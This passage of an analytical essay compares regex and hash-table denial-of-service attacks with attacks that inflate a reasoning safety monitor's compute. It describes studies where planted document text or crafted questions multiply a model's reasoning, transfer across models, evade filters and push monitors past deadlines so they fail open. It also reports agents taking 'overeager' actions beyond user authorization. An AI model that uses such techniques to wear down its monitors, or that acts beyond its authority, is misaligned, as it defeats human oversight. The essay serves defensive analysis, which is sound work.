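Rust and Go take the simplest approach and leave out the features that lockstep matching can't support. Even then, the size of the regex matters. A pattern that matches exactly 1,000 repetitions may need a machine with 1,000 or more states, which can take a lot of time or memory to build. This is mainly a concern if outsiders can supply the regex as well as the text.

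### What linear engines give up

The most important feature missing from lockstep engines is the backreference, which requires a later part of the text to repeat an earlier one. For example, `(cat|dog)\1` matches catcat and dogdog but not catdog. A lockstep engine records which places in the pattern it could have reached, but not how it got there, so after the first word it has no record of whether the second must be cat or dog.

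Better programming is unlikely to solve this. *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2023) notes that backreferences make matching NP-hard, so a method guaranteed to be fast on every pattern and text could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

Linear-time engines often leave out lookarounds too. These check the text before or after a match without including it, so a programmer can search for a year that comes immediately after the letters PLDI. Unlike backreferences, at least some lookarounds can be matched in linear time. EPFL's *Adding linear-time lookbehinds to RE2* describes how to add a form of lookbehind, a lookaround that checks earlier text, to Google's engine. So some features are missing from linear engines only because nobody had worked out how to support them.

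### Memoization in Ruby

Ruby's developers wanted to keep their existing regexes working. In Ruby's *Feature #17837*, a request for a regex timeout, the proposer advised against switching to RE2 because "way too much would break". Ruby 3.2, released in December 2022, kept the backtracking engine and added memoization, which stores results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again.

The engine records each pair of text position and machine state from which it has already failed to find a match. In the aaab example, the attempts (aaa) and (aa)(a) both reach the b having just finished a group. Once the first fails there, the engine can abandon the second immediately. There are at most m × n such pairs, so the running time falls to O(mn), the same as for lockstep matching. In Ruby's 28-letter test, the time fell from 8.6 seconds to 0.01.

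The developers proposed that the engine start recording only once it had backtracked as many times as the text had characters, so ordinary matches would have almost no overhead. Among 1,506 regexes collected from Ruby's standard library and two popular web packages, the one whose records took up the most memory needed about 10 bytes per character of text.

The method couldn't handle 118 of those regexes, or 7.8%. Backreferences are again a problem, since an attempt that failed after capturing "cat" might have succeeded after capturing "dog". The initial version also excluded lookarounds and some counted repetitions. According to the Ruby 3.2 release notes, "many (but not all)" matches now take linear time, and the same version added a function that programmers can use to check whether a particular regex can be matched in linear time.

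### Optional engines and limits

V8 gained a lockstep regex engine in 2020, which added only about 1,600 lines to an existing 14,700. But the new engine was still experimental and off by default in Node.js when Bhuiyan and colleagues examined it, and patterns with features it didn't support went to the backtracking engine.

V8 also has a setting that starts with backtracking, which is fast on most inputs, and switches to the lockstep engine after 50,000 backtracks. Java's hash tables similarly convert a crowded bucket into a tree. Both accept the overhead of a worst-case guarantee only when it seems necessary. A proposal before TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, would let programmers request linear matching explicitly and provide an alternative for patterns that don't support it.

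Microsoft's .NET has had a regex timeout since 2012 and a linear-time engine since 2022, but programmers have to turn both on. PHP and Perl count matching steps and stop at a limit. These limits work with every regex feature, including those that linear-time engines reject, such as backreferences.

A limit cuts a slow search short but doesn't speed it up. In Cox's 2007 tests, PCRE, the regex library that PHP uses, began giving wrong answers at 23 letters because it stopped searching before reaching the match. A security filter that treats an abandoned search as "no match" therefore fails open, as a reasoning monitor can when it runs out of time.

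Time limits are also hard to set, because legitimate requests fail if the limit is too short and the server isn't protected if it is too long. According to the Ruby proposal, the right value depends on the length of the input and the load on the system, among other things.

Python had neither an engine-level defense nor a built-in regex timeout. Bhuiyan and colleagues, whose data run to January 2025, found no documented change since an earlier analysis in 2021. Python programmers could still protect themselves by installing RE2, but they had to give up the features it lacks.

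### The test on 1,000 patterns

To test how well the repairs worked, the reviewers took 1,000 regexes from open-source software that a detection tool had marked as potentially slow. The tool predicted exponential time for half of them and polynomial time, such as quadratic, for the rest, and generated a slow input for each. The reviewers ran these inputs on engine versions from before and after the repairs. They counted a regex as exponential if an input with fewer than 500 repetitions of the problematic text took over five seconds to process.

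The repaired engines had far fewer slow matches. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript but persisted in Ruby and Java. Some polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java.

The reviewers turned on the optional defenses for C# and JavaScript, so a typical program in either language would do worse. But the sample contained only regexes that a tool had already flagged, so it doesn't show how common slow patterns are in ordinary code.

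### How serious is the threat?

Many programmers think security researchers have exaggerated the threat of ReDoS, and that view is reasonable. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a real ReDoS attack. The Stack Overflow and Cloudflare outages were accidents. Attackers still seem to prefer flooding, perhaps because it requires no knowledge of the target's code.

The research also provides less evidence about real systems than the number of papers suggests. Only seven of the 35 papers simulated an attack on a complete application, and only one measured how much the service deteriorated for other users. Many papers assumed that attackers could send very long inputs. In one case, a ten-second delay required between 100,000 and a million characters, while two common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000 characters.

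A slow regex doesn't necessarily make a program vulnerable. The regex may process only a configuration file that outsiders can't change. Wüstholz and colleagues describe a slow email check that is harmless because the program first rejects addresses over 254 characters. When they took such restrictions into account, they still found 41 exploitable vulnerabilities in 150 Java programs, with a false-positive rate of 11%.

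Scanners that look only at the regex produce many more false alarms, and developers have grown tired of them. A maintainer of a charting library called the reports "generally a huge waste of time" because the library almost never handles user input. Developers on the code-hosting site GitHub accepted about half of the automated updates that fixed ReDoS flaws, a lower rate than for other security updates.

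The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem, since victims don't always publish what happened or even identify the cause. The two outages also show that heavily used production systems can contain regexes slow enough to bring them down. An attacker who found such a regex would only have to submit text that triggers the slowdown, as the Stack Overflow post did by accident.

The reviewers ran their own, more realistic test. They built small web applications around ten libraries with known flaws, put them on single-processor cloud servers and sent 100 malicious requests per second for ten seconds alongside ordinary traffic. With 5,000-character inputs, about 75% of ordinary requests timed out in the application using semgrep, a code-analysis tool, and 72% in the one using black, a Python code formatter. Replacing the regex engine with RE2 cut these figures to zero and 14%.

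Official severity scores were a poor guide to the damage. A flaw rated 7.5 out of 10 barely affected average response times, while one rated 5.3 cut the server's throughput by more than 90%. Longer inputs didn't always do more damage either. A 5,000-character input that exploited a flaw in the web framework Django reduced throughput to about a tenth, but a 10,000-character input had no effect because the hosting platform rejected headers that long.

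## What determines a reasoning monitor's cost, and can an outsider raise it?

A hash table or a regex engine follows a fixed procedure, so a programmer can work out its worst case in advance. A reasoning monitor's cost depends on how much text it reads and how much it writes, and the model determines how much it writes as it runs. Several research groups have found inputs that make models write many times more text.

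### Operations per token

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a value computed from the text and adds the product to a running sum. A model with P parameters therefore performs about 2P operations per token, whether the token is input or output. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models P counts only that part.

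A monitor with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token. Reading 4,000 tokens, including its policy and the content it has to judge, therefore takes about 64 trillion operations. Writing 300 tokens before its verdict adds 4.8 trillion, while writing 15,000 adds 240 trillion.

The model also has to relate each token to the ones before it, through a mechanism called attention. This takes more work as the text gets longer, because there are more earlier tokens to compare. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) gives the approximate cost of processing one token, when t tokens are already in view, as

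2P + 4tLd.

Here L is the number of layers, the stages every token passes through, and d is the combined width of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that compare tokens. Suppose the example monitor has 32 layers and a combined width of 4,096, which is typical for its size. With 4,000 tokens in context, attention adds about 2 billion operations to the basic 16 billion. The two terms are equal at about 30,500 tokens.

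To get the total for a whole input, let n be the number of tokens the monitor reads and T the number it writes. The text in view grows from nothing to n + T tokens, so on average it is half that length, and the sum is

C(n, T) ≈ 2P(n + T) + 2Ld(n + T)².

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the text and the second with its square. For the example monitor, attention accounts for about 7% of the operations when T is 300 and 24% when T is 15,000. When a 405-billion-parameter model reads a million tokens, attention takes about five times as many operations as everything else, according to *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024).

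### From operations to seconds

Counting operations is a misleading way to estimate delay. In the example, reading takes 13 times as many operations as writing 300 tokens, yet the writing usually takes longer because the hardware has to fetch every parameter from memory again for each token it writes. It can fetch each parameter just once for many tokens read together.

If the monitor writes 50 tokens per second, 300 tokens take 6 seconds and 15,000 take 5 minutes. The 5-minute figure is probably too low. According to *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the time per token grows roughly linearly with the total length of the text, because the hardware also has to load stored results for all the earlier tokens.

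A third measure of cost is money. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists February 2026 prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of $1.75 per million tokens read and $14 per million written. The table applies those prices to the same token counts.

| Measure | 300 tokens written | 15,000 tokens written | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, including reading | 74 trillion | 399 trillion | 5 |
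| Price, including reading | 1.1 cents | 21.7 cents | 19 |
| Writing time | 6 seconds | 5 minutes | 50 |

The same pair of inputs therefore has an amplification of 5, 19 or 50, depending on what is measured. Time is usually the relevant measure for a monitor that delays an action until it reaches a verdict.

A server can generate answers to several requests at once and share each fetch of the parameters among them, so a five-minute request doesn't necessarily block the others. But that request takes up memory until it finishes, and the amount grows with every token.

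### Why T doesn't follow from n

The formula takes T as given, but the main difficulty is determining T. The amount of reasoning can differ greatly between two inputs of the same length, or between two runs on the same input.

Chen and colleagues tested how well one can predict the cost of a query before sending it. They ran nearly 12,000 queries across eight models and nine sets of tasks. Always guessing the model's average cost gave a mean error of 3.98 cents. Accounting for prompt length reduced the error only to 3.94 cents. Looking up the cost of similar past queries reduced it to 3.06 cents, but helped mostly with models whose costs varied little. That method explained 54% of the variation for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended reasoning, and 0.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

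They then had three models answer the same 60 competition mathematics problems six times each. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it used 9.7 times as many. No predictor can remove this variation, because the input is identical every time. The variation arises because the model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one partly at random, and a different choice early on can make the reasoning much longer.

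Token use also depends on the problem's difficulty. *OckBench* (2025) compares nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models and finds that they generally use more tokens on harder problems. On problems the models rarely solve, token use still varies widely and is often large, so they don't reliably stop early when they are making no progress.

The operator's settings also affect T, sometimes without the operator noticing. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 defaulted to high effort and adaptive reasoning when a request specified neither, and that reasoning had to be switched off explicitly. A developer who builds a monitor on such a model and keeps the defaults will have an expensive monitor.

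Occasionally a model fails to stop generating output. In data collected for *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off produced 870,000 output tokens on an instruction-following test, while the version with reasoning turned on produced 48,000. The paper suggests that a missed stop signal or a repetitive loop may have caused this. It excludes the pair from its averages, but an operator running a monitor on a live queue would still have to handle such a run.

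The idea of a worst case is more complicated for a model that picks tokens at random than for a search tree, which makes the same comparisons every time it receives the same list. The model nearly always has some chance, however small, of continuing instead of stopping, so almost any input could in principle keep it running until it reaches the token cap. The strict worst case is therefore the same for nearly every input of a given length and does little to identify the dangerous ones. It makes more sense to divide the expected computation for a chosen input by the expected computation for an ordinary one. An outsider who wants to slow a monitor down has to raise the expected computation.

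### Do outsiders control what a monitor reads?

An algorithmic complexity attack works only if outsiders control some of the input, can predict what will be slow to process, can send enough of it, and face no safeguard that limits the damage. Monitors meet the first condition almost by definition, because they are used mainly to check text from untrusted sources.

How much of the monitor's input a person controls depends on their role. Operators write the policy, which can be a large share of the 4,000 tokens in the example. Users write the requests. If the monitor supervises an agent, it may also read web pages, emails or code that the agent has retrieved, and strangers can write those. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) assumes this kind of access. The attacker can send test queries to the model, or to a substitute, but attacks by altering a source that an application later reads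 for an innocent user.

A monitor that sees only the agent's proposed actions is less exposed, because an outsider has to influence the agent first, but it has less information for judging those actions. Removing the outsider's text from the input altogether would prevent the outsider from increasing the monitor's computation, but it would also defeat the monitor's purpose.

### Measured amplification in reasoning models

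Most of the evidence comes from general reasoning models, which answer questions or carry out tasks, rather than from monitors. Kumar and colleagues tested nine of these models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Each model answered questions using a document, with and without changes meant to prolong the model's reasoning. The researchers counted reasoning tokens in both cases and checked whether the answers were still correct.

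The largest increases were 13-fold on FreshQA (factual questions), 46-fold on SQuAD (reading comprehension), and 12-fold on MuSR (multi-step reasoning about a story). Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points, so users would have had little reason to notice anything except the delay.

The 46-fold figure comes from o1, which used about 160 reasoning tokens on an ordinary SQuAD question and 7,440 on an altered one. On FreshQA, its count rose from 570 to 7,150. The increase was almost the same in both tests, but the ratio was more than three times as high on SQuAD because its ordinary questions take so little reasoning. Results also varied by model. Mistral's reasoning model used only about three times as many tokens on the altered FreshQA documents, and DeepSeek-R1's count rose by less than half on one of the MuSR tasks.

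Liu and colleagues measured how many tokens models write in response to short questions sent to them directly. Across ten models, the most effective set of questions produced an average of 18,759 tokens, counting both the reasoning and the answer. That is about 16 times the average for simple factual questions (1,158) and about 4 times the average for trickier everyday questions (4,268). They also report a ratio of 286.7, but this is output tokens divided by question tokens, so it mainly reflects how short the questions were.

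The hostile questions used only 57% more tokens than ordinary problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, which averaged 11,926 tokens on the same models. A service that students use for difficult homework already has to handle requests that use almost as many tokens as the hostile questions. A safety monitor's ordinary inputs are usually much easier to process, so an outsider has more room to increase its token use.

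In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked commercial services without access to the models' internals. The slides for their 2026 conference talk of the same name report consistently long outputs from all eight services tested, with output limited to 4,096 tokens. They spent well under a dollar to find an effective input.

Newer models have not become more resistant. Kumar and colleagues found that o3-mini (January 2025) wrote 2,180 reasoning tokens in response to altered documents, and GPT-5 (August 2025) wrote about 3,600. Among Anthropic's models, the count rose from 1,710 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to about 3,900 for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

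### Can an attacker predict which inputs are slow?

The attack on Perl depended on a deterministic hash function. Reasoning models are random, and the cost of the same query can vary almost tenfold between runs, so one could reasonably expect the second condition to fail.

Variation in reasoning length between runs doesn't protect a monitor, because an attacker needs only a high average. Liu and colleagues ran each of their questions three times. The spread around the mean was about 16% for their most effective set, against 18% for the AIME problems. On one model, Nemotron 3, another of their sets averaged 32,530 tokens with a spread of just 1%. Part of that consistency comes from the output limit, since runs that reach it all end at the same length. This makes no difference to the operator, whose monitor still generates nearly the maximum number of tokens every time.

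An attacker may not need access to the model under attack. Kumar and colleagues prepared text with one model and tried it on others. The table shows the factor by which each model's reasoning token use increased.

| Text prepared with | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

The attack text transferred unevenly between models, but transfer never failed completely. Text prepared with o1 worked slightly better on DeepSeek-R1 than text prepared with DeepSeek-R1 itself. By contrast, strings prepared to cause hash collisions in one version of Perl had almost no effect on another. Language models from different companies have much more in common than two hash functions do, because they are trained in similar ways on similar text. Keeping secret which model a monitor uses is therefore a weaker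 protection than keeping a hash seed secret.

These three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the test was small. It shows that transfer is possible, but the exact ratios probably don't apply to current models.

### How much slow input does it take?

Suppose a fraction f of the inputs each take A times as long as an ordinary one. Their share of the total processing time is

fA / (fA + 1 − f).

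With the example monitor's amplification of 50, slow inputs take up about a third of the monitor's time if they make up 1% of all inputs, and 85% if they make up 10%.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of one server with eight graphics chips that handles requests in order, one at a time. When one request in ten was hostile and the output limit was about 32,000 tokens, hostile requests took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the server's output of ordinary answers fell from 8.5 to 4.3 per minute. When only one request in a hundred was hostile, hostile requests still took up 20.7% of the time. With one in ten hostile and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they took up 27.4%.

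The simulation probably exaggerates the damage, because real servers usually work on many requests at once. Li and colleagues tested an actual server with 16 processors and saw a larger effect. At five to ten hostile requests per minute, the server's output fell to as little as 1% of normal and response times rose up to 100-fold. The 100-fold delay differs from amplification because it includes the time requests spent waiting behind others. The talk also describes memory usage doubling during one test, until some processes ran out of memory and crashed.

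A large provider could easily handle ten such requests a minute, since sixteen processors is a small installation by its standards, but a company that runs its own monitor on a few machines could not. In a two-stage monitor, only the slow inputs that reach the reasoning check matter, and that check often has much less capacity than the first one because operators expect to need it rarely.

### Do existing safeguards contain the damage?

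Providers commonly limit how many requests each customer can make. These limits work against floods of requests, but Li and colleagues' server test stayed within the ten requests per minute that they describe as a typical limit. Per-customer limits help even less if the attack text comes from a web page, because the requests then come from many legitimate users.

A service could also try to recognize hostile inputs. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text, a language model that judged whether a question was meant to prolong reasoning, and a check on the first 2,000 tokens of output. Together these flagged 1.6% of the hostile questions and 1.1% of the honest AIME problems, barely better than flagging at random. The filters did catch every example from two older attacks that used very long or garbled text, so an attacker would at least have to avoid such text.

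Safety monitors did no better at detecting the altered documents. Kumar and colleagues ran the documents through three existing products, including Meta's Llama Guard, and none flagged anything. These products look for harmful content or attempts to take over a model, and the altered text contained neither. Kumar and colleagues concede that a filter designed specifically for this kind of text could catch it.

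Fair scheduling keeps a single request from monopolizing the hardware. In a scheme that Li and colleagues evaluated, the server writes about 1,024 tokens for one request and then moves on to the next. Long but legitimate requests take longer to finish. For a monitor, this would protect the items queued behind a slow one, but the slow item would wait even longer for its verdict.

That leaves token caps, which limit the cost of each input but can end the reasoning before the monitor reaches a verdict. The caps also have to cover hidden reasoning tokens. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, warns that for some reasoning models the usual output limit doesn't apply to these tokens, though the customer still pays for them.

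Researchers have also tested monitors directly. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports hostile inputs that transferred among eight guardrail models and made responses up to 148 times slower. It also reports that simple defenses did not solve the problem.

### Real incidents and laboratory evidence

None of these studies records a deliberate attack of this kind outside the researchers' own experiments. The closest real cases are accidents. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents ran up unexpected costs, using public bug reports from 21 software projects. In the largest documented loss, one user spent about $2,150. Across the wider collection, which also includes missing safeguards and requests for new ones, the most common cause was an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the collection shows that runaway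 costs recur but not how often.

The situation resembles that of regexes, which have caused documented outages but no confirmed attacks. The lack of known attacks is even harder to interpret for reasoning models. One run can use ten times as much compute as another by chance, so an operator who notices one slow verdict has no particular reason to suspect an attacker. Many providers also hide the reasoning, which would be the most obvious evidence.

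The laboratory results also call for caution. The field is young, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that its scope and central questions are still unclear. Researchers who propose an attack naturally emphasize its best result, so "up to 46 times" describes one model on one test. Results from one setting also may not hold in another. Liu and colleagues designed the ReasoningBomb method for questions that the model receives directly. When Kumar and colleagues tried it on o1 in a setup where the model reads a document to answer someone else's question, it increased reasoning by a factor of only about 1.1 and made the answers less accurate.

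That difference matters because a monitor has to judge whether a text is safe, not answer it. A question that takes a general model 20,000 tokens to solve may take a monitor a few hundred to classify as harmless. The results for general models therefore show that reasoning length can be manipulated, but not how much a particular monitor would slow down. The direct tests on guardrails are better evidence for that, although we can infer little about the typical case from a maximum of 148.

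However, an attacker may need far less than the maximum. Suppose the example monitor has a deadline of 30 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, it runs out of time after 1,500 tokens, only five times its usual 300. Seven of the nine models that Kumar and colleagues tested showed at least a fivefold increase on FreshQA, and all nine did on SQuAD. Even if monitors are half as susceptible as those models, they would still miss the deadline on many inputs chosen by an attacker. Whether the system fails open or closed would then determine what happens to those inputs.

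## Can the worst case be designed out of a reasoning monitor?

Programmers repaired hash tables and regex engines in two main ways. Some switched to a method with a bounded worst case, such as a balanced tree or a lockstep engine. Others kept the original method and added a secret random number. A monitor's worst case can be bounded by giving up written reasoning, which seems to reduce accuracy a little on familiar policies and considerably more on new ones. Finding a monitor's equivalent of the secret number is much harder.

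### Monitors that don't write

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and produces a list of numbers summarizing it. A small final layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible label. Because an encoder generates no tokens, T in the cost formula is zero, and the number of operations depends only on the input's length, not its content. The amplification at any given length is therefore 1.

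*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, June 2026) presents an encoder of this kind, LeanGuard, and tests whether a monitor loses accuracy by not reasoning. Na trained two versions of the same 1.24-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same 127,465 labeled conversations. One version learned to write out its reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Comparing LeanGuard with a large reasoning monitor would not have isolated the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in size, design and earlier training.

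Na tested a version of the monitor that reasoned and one that didn't on 13 public test sets. Each was scored using F1, which combines the share of harmful items a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. Averaged over three training runs each, the version that reasoned scored 81.35 and the other scored 81.42. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

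LeanGuard has 395 million parameters and scored 82.90. GuardReasoner, a reasoning monitor trained on the same data, scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard's underlying model is newer than GuardReasoner's, so Na claims only that a small encoder is good enough, not that encoders are better in general.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than the reasoning monitor, from the formula

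cost ratio ≳ (T + 1) × (reasoning model's parameters / encoder's parameters).

With 100 reasoning tokens, this comes to a little over 300. But the formula assumes that the reasoning model processes the whole input again for every token it writes. Models usually store their earlier results and process only the new token. With stored results, a model that reads 512 tokens and writes 100 performs only about four times as many operations as LeanGuard. For a single input, the saving in time is probably closer to Na's figure, because the reasoning model takes about a hundred steps in sequence and the encoder takes one.

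An operator worried about worst-case inputs should care more about a monitor's maximum computation than about how much it saves on average. LeanGuard performs roughly 0.4 trillion operations on any 512-token input, so a robot's controller can reserve a fixed time slot for the check. Only the token cap limits how much computation the reasoning version of the same model can use.

### Why the reasoning added so little

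Reasoning can improve a monitor's verdict only if it sometimes changes that verdict. To test this, Na had the monitor reason about each input several times and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal state. The classifier put the probability of "harmful" at about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, so the verdict was apparently fixed before the model wrote its reasons.

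Reasoning may even worsen detection when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. Na set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while the reasoning monitor caught 10.1%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a similar problem. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but it also pushed the models toward near-certainty, even when they were wrong. In one example, a model's estimate of the chance that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. An operator can't filter out such mistakes by raising the threshold, because they score as high as the correct alarms.

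LeanGuard's result also depends on short inputs. A window of 512 tokens was enough to match the smaller GuardReasoner, but Na points out that most of the public test items are short or have the decisive content near the beginning. A web page or an agent's activity log can be far longer. The operator can reject longer inputs, or split them and check every piece. Checking an 8,000-token document this way takes 16 passes, so compute still grows only in proportion to length, but the model judges each piece without seeing the others.

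### New policies

Regex engines with a bounded worst case give up backreferences. A classifier like LeanGuard gives up the ability to read a new policy.

For a policy that rarely changes, this may be no loss. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. But a company that needs to enforce a policy the day after writing it doesn't have that many examples.

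Two studies compared models with and without reasoning on both familiar and new policies. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to moderate content. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter Korean office assistant, which isn't a safety monitor but also has to apply a written policy to a request. It chooses one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for confirmation, passing the request to a person or refusing.

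| Study | Measure | Familiar policies, no reasoning | Familiar policies, reasoning | New policies, no reasoning | New policies, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues | F1 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Han and colleagues | Accuracy (%) | 94.1 | 93.5 | 70.7 | 88.0 |

On familiar policies, the office assistant wrote a median of 542 tokens and took 8.89 seconds when it reasoned, compared with one token and 0.085 seconds when it didn't. The extra time brought no detectable gain in accuracy. On new policies, reasoning raised accuracy by 17.3 percentage points. These 300 test cases came from hidden rules that a program could execute, so the correct answers followed from the rules and didn't need hand labeling. The cases are artificial, and a real company's policies may be easier or harder.

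For content moderation, nearly all of the benefit of reasoning came from one test set, whose policies contradict the usual rules. For example, a game's policy might permit slurs, or a law firm's might permit graphic descriptions. Reasoning raised F1 on that set from 81.8 to 88.2. On another set, with policies such as a ban on financial advice, it raised F1 only from 87.1 to 87.6.

More training can replace some of the reasoning, but only for rules that the developers anticipate. Han and colleagues gave their model extra examples of two distinctions it found difficult, and its accuracy without reasoning rose by 17.5 and 20 points on them. Its accuracy on a third distinction, which the extra examples didn't cover, did not detectably change.

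Some monitors accept a written policy and answer immediately, but they combine flexibility with speed only if they follow the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG*. For each unsafe item, they deleted from the policy only the rule that the item broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a monitor built for custom policies, changed its verdict on 36% of the items. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, changed its verdict on 64% without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard had apparently learned what unsafe content usually looks like and relied on that instead of the rules.

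Permission to act is an even clearer case, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who authorized it. A refund that was allowed on Monday may be forbidden on Tuesday if a manager has since withdrawn the agent's authority. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight monitors on 160 such cases, half of them forbidden. Two reasoning models, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B, got every case right. Qwen3Guard, which checks content against a fixed list of categories, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap, because the monitors also differed in size and instructions, and Qwen3Guard wasn't built for this task. But the results do show that a good score on harmful content is little evidence that a monitor can make other kinds of judgment.

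Na anticipates this objection. The LeanGuard results may mean that current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help, and Na expects it to help with policies that involve several steps, combinations of rules, or lookups. The experiments also covered only small models trained to reason before a verdict, not large general-purpose reasoning models.

An operator can therefore choose the method by policy, using a classifier for settled rules and a reasoning monitor for new ones. Sreedhar and colleagues recommend something similar, with one model that can work in either mode. Choosing by policy also makes sense for security, because the operator writes the policy and an outsider can't move the monitor into its slower mode by changing the input. A programmer makes the same kind of choice by checking whether a regex can run in linear time before putting it on a server.

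### Reasoning in a fixed number of steps

A model can do a fixed amount of extra work, as a middle option between a single pass and open-ended writing. *LPG* proposes a monitor, also called LPG, that reasons in latent tokens, which are lists of numbers the model feeds back into itself in place of words. The monitor uses ten latent tokens, some to work out what the user wants and the rest to find the relevant rules. It then writes a short verdict naming any rules broken. The number of latent tokens doesn't depend on the input, and the verdict can't usefully be longer than the list of rules.

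The 4-billion-parameter version of LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy on policy benchmarks and ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. These benchmarks resemble LPG's training data, so the accuracy figure may be somewhat inflated. The model also reached an F1 of 96.4 on HarmBench, a test set from outside that data.

Nobody can read latent tokens, so using them removes one of the main attractions of a reasoning monitor. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* addresses this by adding two small components to the same model. One produces the verdict from latent reasoning, and the other turns the latent states back into a readable explanation on request. The time it takes to write the explanation still varies, but the action no longer has to wait for it.

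Other designs do no reasoning at run time. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning only during training. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder that takes its task definitions as part of the input, which might give it some of the flexibility of a written policy in a single pass.

### Two-stage monitors in practice

Most operators who want reasoning without using it for every check use a two-stage monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a well-documented one called auto mode. It replaces the earlier approval prompts for each command, and users accepted 93% of those prompts.

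According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, simple rules first allow edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model. The model is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and answers with a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, it examines the same input again and reasons before giving a final verdict. This second pass can reuse nearly all the computation from the first reading, so most of the added computation goes into writing the reasoning and verdict.

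| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter flags about 850 and the reasoning stage clears about 810 of those, leaving about 40 blocked. But the reasoning stage examines only flagged actions, so it can't catch anything the filter missed. It may also clear some dangerous actions that the filter flagged, so adding it can raise the miss rate but can't lower it.

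In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reasoning correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because the sample is small: about nine of 52 actions were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic has since published results for the whole system, but not for each stage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, improvements to the system lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7%. These commands and attacks differ from the 52 real cases, so the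 figures don't show whether the 17% has improved.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, missing 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. The test used 128 scenarios based on four routine tasks, such as restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Rules let some of the missed actions through before they reached the language model, but the miss rate was still 70% among the actions that did reach it. This is a second-hand account, and another Claude model did much of the labeling, so it is weaker evidence than the original study would be. Still, it suggests the miss rate depends heavily on how ambiguous the requests are.

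OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has two stages, but its low-compute stage is a sandbox, a restricted environment where most actions can run without approval. A separate agent reviews actions that need to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of them, so nearly all of its work goes into actions it allows.

### Average and worst-case cost with two stages

Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the reasoning check and q the fraction of inputs that the cheap check flags. Every input costs c₁, and a fraction q of them cost c₂ as well, so the average cost is

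c₁ + q·c₂.

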